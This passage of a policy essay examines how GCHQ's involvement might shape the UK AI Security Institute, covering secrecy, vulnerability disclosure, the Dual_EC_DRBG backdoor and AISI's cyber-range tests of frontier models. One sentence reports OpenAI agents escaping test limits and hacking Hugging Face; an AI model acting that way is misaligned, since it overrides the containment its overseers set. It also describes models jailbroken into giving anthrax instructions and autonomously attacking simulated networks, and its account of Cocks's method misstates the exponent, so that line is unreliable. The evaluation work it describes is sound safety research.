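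Ellis did not know how to build such a system. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found a way in 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender turns the message into a number m smaller than n, raises m to the power n, divides by n and sends the remainder. Someone who knows p and q can work back to m, but nobody knew a quick way to find p and q from n. In 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, in which two people exchange numbers openly and arrive at the same secret key.

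GCHQ published none of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University announced the idea of public keys in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later, three researchers at MIT came up with a version of Cocks's method. Secure payments and messages on the internet grew out of this public work. GCHQ acknowledged its staff's discoveries in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

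Secrecy delayed public knowledge by only a few years, because other people happened to make the same discoveries. A similar delay could be too long for AI. If GCHQ staff found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and kept it secret, companies might release several generations of models before anyone else found it.

But Ellis, Cocks and Williamson worked for GCHQ on its own problems, whereas AISI is a civilian institute that publishes regularly. Their story is a better warning about research at a joint laboratory such as LASR, where GCHQ is a partner, than about AISI's alignment team.

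### The costs to research

Secrecy makes results hard to check. In spring 2024 AISI tested five models with more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI declined to name the models. If a university had run its own tests and got much lower scores, it could not have told whether AISI had made a mistake, asked easier questions or tested different models.

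Secrecy around AI safety tests can be explained without GCHQ's influence. Testers often keep questions private because a model that has seen them in training can answer from memory. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from its first year, the AI Security Institute suggested that companies guarantee not to log its tests. It also wanted to give companies enough information to trust its results without revealing its full methods. These precautions make cheating harder, though they also make the tests harder to reproduce.

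Another drawback is that an institute with GCHQ's hiring rules would lose much of the world's AI talent, because GCHQ employs only British citizens and vets them heavily. AISI is far less strict. In its 2025 job advertisements, it encouraged people of any nationality to apply. It generally asked for the civil service's basic check and strongly preferred people who could pass a somewhat higher one, though some posts required more vetting.

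A researcher who moved from Toronto to London last year could therefore probably join AISI, but she might struggle to get a security check because the government normally expects about five years' residence in Britain. Without one, she could work on the theory of debate but not on the imagined hospital test. These limits mostly affect research into cyber attacks and weapons, and hardly affect the Alignment Project's grants to outside researchers.

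### What AISI publishes

AISI is fairly open about its tools. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing models, for anyone to use and modify. Inspect handles the prompts, gives models access to tools, manages long conversations and can have one model grade another's answers. In June 2026 AISI released more of its software in an "Engineering Playbook". Outsiders can therefore see how AISI runs and grades its tests, although they often cannot see the test questions.

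AISI has also become more willing to name the models it tests. It refused to do so in May 2024, but that December it published a test of OpenAI's o1 by name. In 2026 it compared the cyber abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed ones. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI published this useful information on a sensitive subject despite its ties to the NCSC.

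The Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, is AISI's broadest publication. It combines two years of tests on subjects including cyber security, biology, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report is organised by general trend rather than by product, so it is more useful for following the technology than for deciding whether to trust a particular model. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. AISI seems to have published separate named results for only a minority of them.

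Both the Trends Report and the Engineering Playbook came out while Adam Beaumont of GCHQ was running AISI, which is evidence against the idea that a director from an intelligence agency would stop it publishing. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI also published its investigation of one of its own testing incidents in August 2026. The government published de Zoete and Burnikell's warning to the prime minister a day after they wrote it.

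None of this shows how much AISI holds back. AISI says it cannot release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material", which could mean intelligence, a company's secrets or instructions for making a weapon. AISI could help outsiders tell these apart by publishing a list of withheld reports, with a date, a general subject and a reason for each. Some reports would be too sensitive even to list, but probably not most.

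### Secrecy that does not come from GCHQ

Some precautions at the AI Security Institute (AISI) look as if they came from an intelligence agency, but AISI gave commercial sensitivity as one of the main reasons for them. Competitors would want to know what an unreleased model can do. In *Early lessons*, AISI described dividing its staff into groups with different access, each with a list of named members and working on a need-to-know basis. It also gave a code name to each main AI company and to each test of an unreleased model.

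Companies also probably have more power than GCHQ over what AISI publishes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on companies' goodwill. If AISI published something a company considered confidential, the company could deny it access to the next model. GCHQ could withhold its expertise, but AISI could still run many of its tests.

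The government publishes its general agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* promises AISI "enhanced technical information exchange" on what frontier models can do. Cooperation with companies does not always mean secrecy, since Google DeepMind (2025) plans to publish joint reports with AISI as well as share proprietary models and data with it.

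Even without any influence from GCHQ, AISI would have reason to keep some dangerous details secret, such as working instructions for anthrax. It also has reason to withhold the exact prompts that get past a model's safeguards, which another scientist would need to reproduce the result but a criminal could use immediately. AISI can publish a success rate and keep the prompts private, or wait until the developer has fixed the problem, but either choice leaves outsiders taking some of its work on trust.

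GCHQ probably contributes mainly information about particular attackers. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that working out how an AI system could cause harm often requires "highly sensitive information" about threat actors, such as hostile states and terrorist groups. Much of that information comes from intelligence.

The table shows how officials might deal with requests for different kinds of material, and what would still be secret if GCHQ stopped working with AISI.

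| Material AISI might hold | Likely exemption | Can the public interest override it? | Would it remain without GCHQ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC description of a state's hacking method | Section 23 | No, until it is a historical record | Only for material already supplied |
| National Crime Agency information about criminals | Section 23, which also lists that agency | No, until it is a historical record | Yes |
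| Dstl research on chemical weapons | Section 24 (national security) or 26 (defence) | Yes | Yes |
| AISI's own prompts for defeating safeguards | Section 24 or 38 (health and safety) | Yes | Yes |
| A company's details of an unreleased model | Section 41 (confidence) or 43 (commercial interests) | Under 43, yes; under 41, only as a defence to a claim of breach of confidence | Yes |

If GCHQ left, AISI could publish more of its future cyber research, and officials would have to justify more of their refusals. But most of the secrecy around weapons and unreleased models would stay. Critics who mainly want to know how a company's new model performed would gain more from a law requiring companies to let AISI publish its results.

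### What Parliament can see

AISI's most persistent questioners in 2026 were MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, although the committee's formal job is to examine the department of that name and AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and the Cabinet Office's most senior official, Cat Little, as witnesses at a public session on 13 October. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided "how or when it will act".

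After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister what rules required companies to report incidents. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also told him she intended to publish it and his reply.

These committees do not normally see GCHQ's secrets, and officials who appear before them can decline to discuss classified work. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine MPs and peers, oversees GCHQ and does see secret material. It takes most of its evidence in private, and the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports. Outside the intelligence agencies, it oversees only certain security units in government, so AISI's move to the Cabinet Office did not automatically bring the institute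 under its oversight.

A joint project could therefore escape full scrutiny. Byrne's committee could ask de Zoete why AISI had chosen to run the hospital test but could not read the NCSC's contribution. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ about that contribution but would have no clear right to examine AISI's choice of research. The public could not easily find out whether the Intelligence and Security Committee had tried to do so, because section 23 also exempts information relating to that committee.

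MPs have also had more routine trouble with AISI, over arranging a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI and that the request "went unconfirmed until this week", almost two months later. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

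Byrne gave no reason for the delay. Secrecy is not an obvious explanation, because the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. Over the same summer, AISI moved to another department, changed director and dealt with its own testing incident. Any of these could have slowed a reply, though a public body should still answer MPs in less than two months.

MPs' concerns about secrecy have mostly been about companies. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 the science committee found that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release, and called on the next government to name any developer that had refused. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. These include having no legal power to obtain models, no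 independent checks on companies' safety claims and no compulsory incident reporting. None of the ten is about classification or the intelligence agencies.

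## The conflict between defending systems and exploiting them

GCHQ's secrecy matters more because the agency has two conflicting jobs. Its NCSC advises the country on making systems secure, but GCHQ also benefits when some systems stay insecure. Suppose a hospital in Leeds and a hostile country's foreign ministry use the same make of router. If GCHQ staff find a flaw in it, they can tell the manufacturer, which will then fix the ministry's router as well as the hospital's. Or they can keep the flaw secret and use it to read the ministry's email, but this leaves the hospital exposed to anyone else who finds it.

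GCHQ has exploited Cisco routers, which organisations across Britain also used. In a leaked 2008 warrant application, the agency wrote that reverse-engineering the routers' software had helped it get into Pakistan's internet exchange and, from there, reach almost any internet user in the country.

This objection applies even if GCHQ acts in good faith. Its two jobs, defending systems and exploiting them, are both lawful but sometimes require opposite decisions about the same piece of equipment. The conflict is relevant to AISI because AI models now find security flaws themselves. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. Anyone who tests such models for hacking ability is likely to find flaws that GCHQ would want to keep secret and exploit.

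### How GCHQ decides which flaws to keep

In November 2018, GCHQ published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability, acknowledging that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find" (GCHQ, 2018). It calls this the equities process, in which an "equity" is a flaw that GCHQ knows about.

The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes who decides whether to disclose a flaw. It was published by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a judge-led body that inspects the intelligence agencies' use of their powers. A technical panel of experts from the agencies examines the flaw, and an Equity Board, which can include people from other departments, considers whether to disclose it. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC. Difficult cases can go up to an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive.

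GCHQ starts from the position that it should disclose the flaw. It can keep it secret only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Under GCHQ's published criteria, officials consider whether anyone can repair the flaw or work around it, how much intelligence it would provide and whether there is another way to get that intelligence. They also consider how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much damage that could do in Britain. Punchline Gloucester reported that the intelligence purpose must be current or in the near future. Officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if they get new evidence, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

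GCHQ's process does not normally cover flaws in products that the manufacturer no longer supports, or flaws that an allied agency put through a similar process before sharing them. The second exemption is more worrying, because an ally could reasonably decide to keep a flaw secret if it does little harm in its own country, even when it does a lot of harm in Britain.

Critics have mostly objected to who sits on the panels. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the decision to publish, but complained that the decision-makers seemed to come "almost exclusively from the British intelligence community". The group, an alliance of technology companies, wanted seats for industry and nongovernmental organisations. ITPro reported that all three bodies consisted of industry experts, but IPCO, which has observed the board, does not describe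 them that way.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make things worse. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that the other agencies would keep looking for flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to hear of them or "have a voice in how they're handled". This is a good argument about flaws that spies find, but it is weaker for flaws that a civilian institute finds, because GCHQ would not otherwise have known about them.

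Other countries divide the decision differently. In Canada, CSE's review board has two chairs, one from the Cyber Centre and one from signals intelligence, who try to reach a consensus. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), the American board sits under the National Security Council, which advises the president, and its secretariat is the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals agency. On paper, Britain gives its defenders the most senior role of the three, although they work for GCHQ.

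### What the inspectors found

IPCO visited GCHQ twice in 2019 to examine the process. The inspectors saw careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time". Keeping fifty flaws may be unreasonable even if keeping any one of them would be reasonable. IPCO also asked GCHQ to consider how ministers could oversee the process better, and was still waiting for the agency's first annual report to the foreign secretary on the subject.

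The main change since 2018 is in IPCO's legal position. It began this work at the invitation of GCHQ's director, who could presumably have withdrawn it. Regulations that came into force on 8 December 2022 gave IPCO a statutory duty to oversee the equities process. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists this oversight among the responsibilities that the commissioner has taken on since 2017 with no additional funding. The government then cut IPCO's budget by about 4%, to £15.31 million for 2025/26, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

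Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has published one account of GCHQ using its equities process, after an investigation in late 2022. As quoted by The Record, it reads: "GCHQ concluded that, as per its equities process, it had no option but to ***". The asterisks replace censored text. The passage then mentions an unacceptable cyber security risk, so GCHQ may have disclosed something, but readers cannot tell what it was or how long the agency had known about it.

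### A flaw in a router

Suppose AISI tests a new model on a cyber range with copies of a router that 20,000 British organisations use. The model finds a previously unknown flaw that lets it take control of the router without a password. AISI staff confirm the result and show it to the NCSC, which helps with AISI's cyber tests.

The first argument for telling the manufacturer is that if one model can find the flaw, another probably can too. Even if the chance of someone else finding it were only 10% a month, the chance over a year would be 72%. The best open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so hackers could soon be running an equally capable model on their own computers, and a review after twelve months might come too late.

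Agencies' secret hacking tools can also leak. In 2017 criminals and hostile states got hold of EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. That May, the WannaCry attackers used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. One critic quoted by Tech Monitor called on governments to report flaws to manufacturers and not "stockpile, sell, or exploit them".

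The case for keeping the flaw secret is that the hostile ministry uses the same router and GCHQ has no other way in. Disclosure also has risks, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old software with the repaired version, and many customers take months to install a repair. WannaCry spread through the EternalBlue flaw two months after Microsoft had released a repair for it. GCHQ might therefore propose keeping the router's flaw secret for a while as the NCSC quietly helps the most important British networks to block an attack, though most of the 20,000 organisations would get no such help.

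AISI is mainly interested in the model. It would want to tell the developer what the model had done, so that the developer could improve its safeguards before release. It would also want to publish the result so that other governments and companies knew what to expect. GCHQ would want as few people as possible to know, because even a vague announcement that a model had broken into common network equipment would start other people looking for the flaw. If GCHQ won the argument, the government would withhold a finding about AI to keep a flaw in one router secret, and the developer might release the model without knowing how dangerous it was.

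It is unclear what rules AISI would have to follow. IPCO's account of the equities process covers flaws found by analysts at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government", which could include AISI. But a flaw only becomes an equity once GCHQ knows about it. If AISI told the manufacturer first, GCHQ would have little left to decide. A model might also find hundreds of flaws in a week, far more than a panel of experts can consider carefully one at a time. The aggregate risk that IPCO raised in 2019 would grow with every flaw GCHQ kept secret.

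In 2019, the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let attackers take complete control of some older Windows computers. Microsoft thought it serious enough to fix even in versions of Windows it no longer supported, which is a reason to doubt GCHQ's exemption for unsupported products. *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019) offered three possible explanations for the disclosure. GCHQ might have found the flaw and reported it immediately, used it until an adversary discovered it, or caught someone else using it. Weaver thought all three would reflect well on the agency. The second would reflect less well than he allows, because other Windows users would have been at risk while GCHQ was using the flaw. Weaver asked GCHQ to reveal which explanation was true, since by then the answer would have taught adversaries nothing new.

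### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-documented case of a signals agency misusing its influence over a civilian technical body involves the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sets cryptographic standards for the US government, and companies around the world follow them. It had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, and the law required it to consult the agency.

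In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others, and researchers soon found that its output was not quite random.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point, but there is no practical way to work out the number from the two points. The standard gave two fixed points, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, s, and outputs most of the resulting point's x-coordinate as its random number. It then multiplies P by s and uses the x-coordinate of that point as its next secret number.

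In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the generator's points, P and Q, could predict its output if they knew a number d such that P = dQ. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the x-coordinate of sQ, where s is the generator's current secret, so an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying the right point by d gives dsQ, which is the same as sP, and the x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret. With about 32 bytes of output, the attacker can predict everything the generator will produce. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of knowing d, but nobody outside the agency could show that it didn't.

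NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for another six years. Implementers could generate their own points, but few did. In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One document described an NSA programme to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies", and The New York Times linked the agency to this standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft guidance. Before that removal, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

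Seven outside experts reviewed NIST's procedures on behalf of its advisory committee and reported in July 2014. One of them, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed the method to leak users' keys to itself. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and that it work more openly and keep better records. It did not tell NIST to stop talking to the agency. NIST's revised procedure, finished in 2016, includes public comment on draft standards and credit for the NSA's contributions.

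The NSA may have expected that only it could use the weakness, but someone else took advantage of the same design. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, had used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in its software, and researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Q in 2012. The intruder could probably decrypt traffic passing through the firewalls.

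NIST is a closer parallel to AISI than the Alan Turing Institute is, because it was a civilian body that needed a signals agency's expertise. NIST's staff could have acted in good faith and still published a compromised standard. But the NSA supplied the method in that standard, whereas there is no public evidence that GCHQ has supplied AISI with a misleading test.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Dual_EC_DRBG made people more suspicious of other NSA work. The NSA also supplied several elliptic curves for a signature standard that the US government adopted in 2000. It generated each curve from a long number called a seed, using a public method that prevented it from choosing the curve directly. But it did not explain where the seeds came from. If it knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried millions of seeds until it found a weak curve.

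The case against these curves is much weaker than the case against Dual_EC_DRBG. Shumow and Ferguson showed how someone who knew the hidden number could predict that generator's output, but nobody has published a comparable weakness in the curves.

Even so, anyone who used the curves had to take the seeds on trust. A note in 2000 recording how the NSA generated them would have given outsiders something to check, and would have taken the agency almost no effort.

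### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the NSA's two jobs again affected civilian research, this time at AI companies. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, working on its own, had discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods used online. These are faults in the underlying mathematics, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public.

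Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the report relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI had reportedly taken precautions of its own in mid-November, when its chief research officer told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

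In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported the request to pause but found it unclear whether every company had agreed. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He approved of this. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' joint statement did not confirm a request or announce a pause.

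Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposed slowing the research in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and she welcomed closer coordination with national security agencies. But she argued that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so stopping the attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also doubted that anyone could keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

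The timing may also favour continuing. Much of the internet is replacing its older cryptography with post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses. In July, before the reports of a pause, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers could still find problems in the new standards before everyone depended on them.

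The case for restraint is that a weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to repair than a flaw in a router, which the manufacturer can fix with one update. Every organisation that uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish switching their own systems only in the first half of 2027, and hospitals and small companies will probably take longer. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' research and use it to break encryption. On this argument, a short pause would do less harm than a theft that happened before organisations had replaced their cryptography.

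Goldwasser has the better argument against a general or lasting pause. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others will soon do the same. Restraint makes more sense for the last step, turning a known weakness into a working attack, because by then defenders know enough to start replacing the system.

The reported arrangement would still have given the NSA a conflict of interest. An agency that breaks codes would have been among the few organisations to know exactly which codes were weak, and could have influenced when everyone else found out. Its public actions were mostly defensive, however. On 2 December it urged an immediate move to the new standards, which will eventually end any advantage it has from the old ones. The episode concerns companies and an American agency, so it shows what a signals agency's influence on AI research can look like but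 is not evidence of what GCHQ does.

### Safeguards

AISI could avoid much of the argument over the hypothetical router by deciding in advance what to do with flaws its models find. It might report each flaw to the manufacturer within a week unless a minister who is not responsible for GCHQ agrees in writing to a delay, and limit any delay to, say, 60 days. The rule should also let AISI tell the model's developer what kind of task the model had completed, even while the flaw's details stayed secret. GCHQ could still argue for keeping a flaw secret, but it would have to persuade someone outside the agency before a fixed date.

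AISI should also record what the agencies contribute. For each joint project, it could note who proposed the test, what information the NCSC supplied, what changes the NCSC asked for and whether AISI agreed. If the NCSC's influence were harmless, these records would help AISI demonstrate that. Some entries would have to stay classified, but a cleared inspector could read them, and AISI could publish the number of projects and disputed requests each year.

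Records are of little use unless someone can judge them. The 2014 reviewers understood the mathematics and did not work for NIST or the NSA. A British review would need people who understand both AI models and network attacks and have clearance to see the tests. IPCO already has a technology advisory panel and access to GCHQ, so it could provide some of what a review needs. But its current role covers GCHQ's decisions about flaws, not AISI's choice of research, and it would need more money to take on that work.

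## The case for intelligence expertise and clearances in model testing

Someone can accept that GCHQ has a conflict of interest and still want it to help AISI test models. The argument for its help starts from the founding paper's claim that only governments can run evaluations on national security. It has four premises:

- Realistic tests need knowledge of real attackers and real weapons.
- Some of that knowledge is classified.
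- Developers share unreleased models only with bodies they trust to protect them.
- No purely civilian body could do the job as well.

If realistic tests need expert knowledge but little of it is secret, AISI can hire people from private security firms without involving GCHQ. If some of that knowledge is secret but developers don't care who has clearance, AISI needs occasional advice rather than a permanent partnership. The case for close ties therefore depends on all four premises, and AISI's work in 2026 provides evidence on each.

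### From puzzles to simulated networks

Researchers used to measure a model's hacking ability mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of data. AISI at first adapted public challenges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on to cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and seldom included the monitoring that a real defender would have.

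One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a skilled person would need 20 hours to finish it. The range tests whether a model can sustain a long plan and recover from mistakes, which a short puzzle cannot test.

In April 2026 AISI tried both kinds of test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part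 of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had done it.

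The simulated company behind the April results had weak security and no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Ministers used the results almost immediately. AISI published them six days after Anthropic announced the model, and on 15 April the science secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that by AISI's assessment the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The new rate would produce an eightfold increase over a year, and the old rate a little under threefold. The ministers did not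 explain what AISI had measured to get these figures. They asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate, follow the NCSC's advice and join its free early warning service.

GCHQ's expertise is hard to find in any of this. AISI credited the NCSC with advice for defenders and a joint blog post, but not with designing The Last Ones. The NCSC was already a partner of AISI's cyber team, so it may have helped informally. According to the published record, though, a civilian team built a test realistic enough to change what ministers told businesses.

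### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges, this time "in consultation with" the NCSC. On 1 December it published results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones. More importantly, AISI did not plant a route through it, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not intend.

The range imitates the network of an invented company that does commercially sensitive research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 completed attempts, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every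 time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The model's median cost was about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI was most struck that the models treated the network as an open research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model would always succeed. A model with an 80% chance of success would still win all twelve about 7% of the time. There are also larger reasons for caution:

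- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold.

AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, one starting outside the network and the other inside. The error also shows that consulting the NCSC did not guarantee a sound experiment.

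The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is a real benefit of the partnership, because AISI can measure what a model does, but the NCSC knows which defences British organisations lack, and they listen to it.

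Neither body has explained what the NCSC contributed to the range itself. Thesis9 mentions standard defensive practices, a study of likely threats and a design review by security experts. Many private consultants do this work. And because AISI planted no attack route, nobody had to copy a method that a hostile state was using. Zero Energy is good evidence that realistic tests need people who know how organisations defend their networks, but weak evidence that those people need secret intelligence.

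### How much of the knowledge is secret

The need for secret knowledge is clearer when testing for weapons risks. When AISI's specialists got a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax, somebody still had to judge whether they would work. A confident but useless recipe is much less dangerous than a correct one, and a government may not want to publish the facts that distinguish them. But the British government's expertise in biological and chemical weapons is mainly at Dstl, the defence laboratory, rather than GCHQ, so the best example of necessary secret knowledge supports a tie to the Ministry of Defence.

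GCHQ's secrets about cyber attacks mostly concern who is attacking, how, and with what success. AISI could use them to decide which tests matter. Suppose a hostile state's hackers have already automated the first half of an attack but need skilled staff for the rest. A model that is good only at the first half would change little, while one that is good at the second half would warrant an urgent warning. AISI could not distinguish these cases using public information if only GCHQ knew what the hackers could do.

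However, the NCSC publishes a good deal of what it knows about real attacks. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers used cheap, openly available models with software originally written for security testing. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attacks used no secret technique. A civilian tester could build a fair imitation of them from the public record. The NCSC's private records presumably have much more detail, including victims' names, but a tester would not need most of it.

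A survey in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the view that secret information matters. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among their priorities. The proposals include governments sharing classified intelligence with AI companies, and a form of vetting suited to people who work with sensitive AI systems.

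The survey was mainly about protecting AI companies from spies and saboteurs, so it bears only indirectly on testing. Several of its lead researchers work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. But if a government can share secrets with a private company, it can also share them with a civilian institute. AISI needs only some cleared staff and a reliable way to ask questions, not a partner in setting its research.

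### Finding flaws in the government's own code

The strongest practical case for working with the NCSC may come from outside model testing. In 2026 the government ran two pilots in which officials used frontier models to defend government systems. According to the Cabinet Office, by October the pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities and to detect possible threats. Ministers planned to extend the programme.

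Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes one trial in which teams spent a month using frontier AI to scan the code of nine government organisations for flaws. The teams did not attack any networks. AISI took part. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint team of the NCSC and the science department, led the work, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

The total counts "potential" vulnerabilities, which can include minor faults and false alarms, so a thousand findings might contain ten serious ones or three hundred. It would also help to know how many an ordinary scanning tool would have caught. But finding even a modest number of serious flaws in nine organisations' systems would be worth a month's work.

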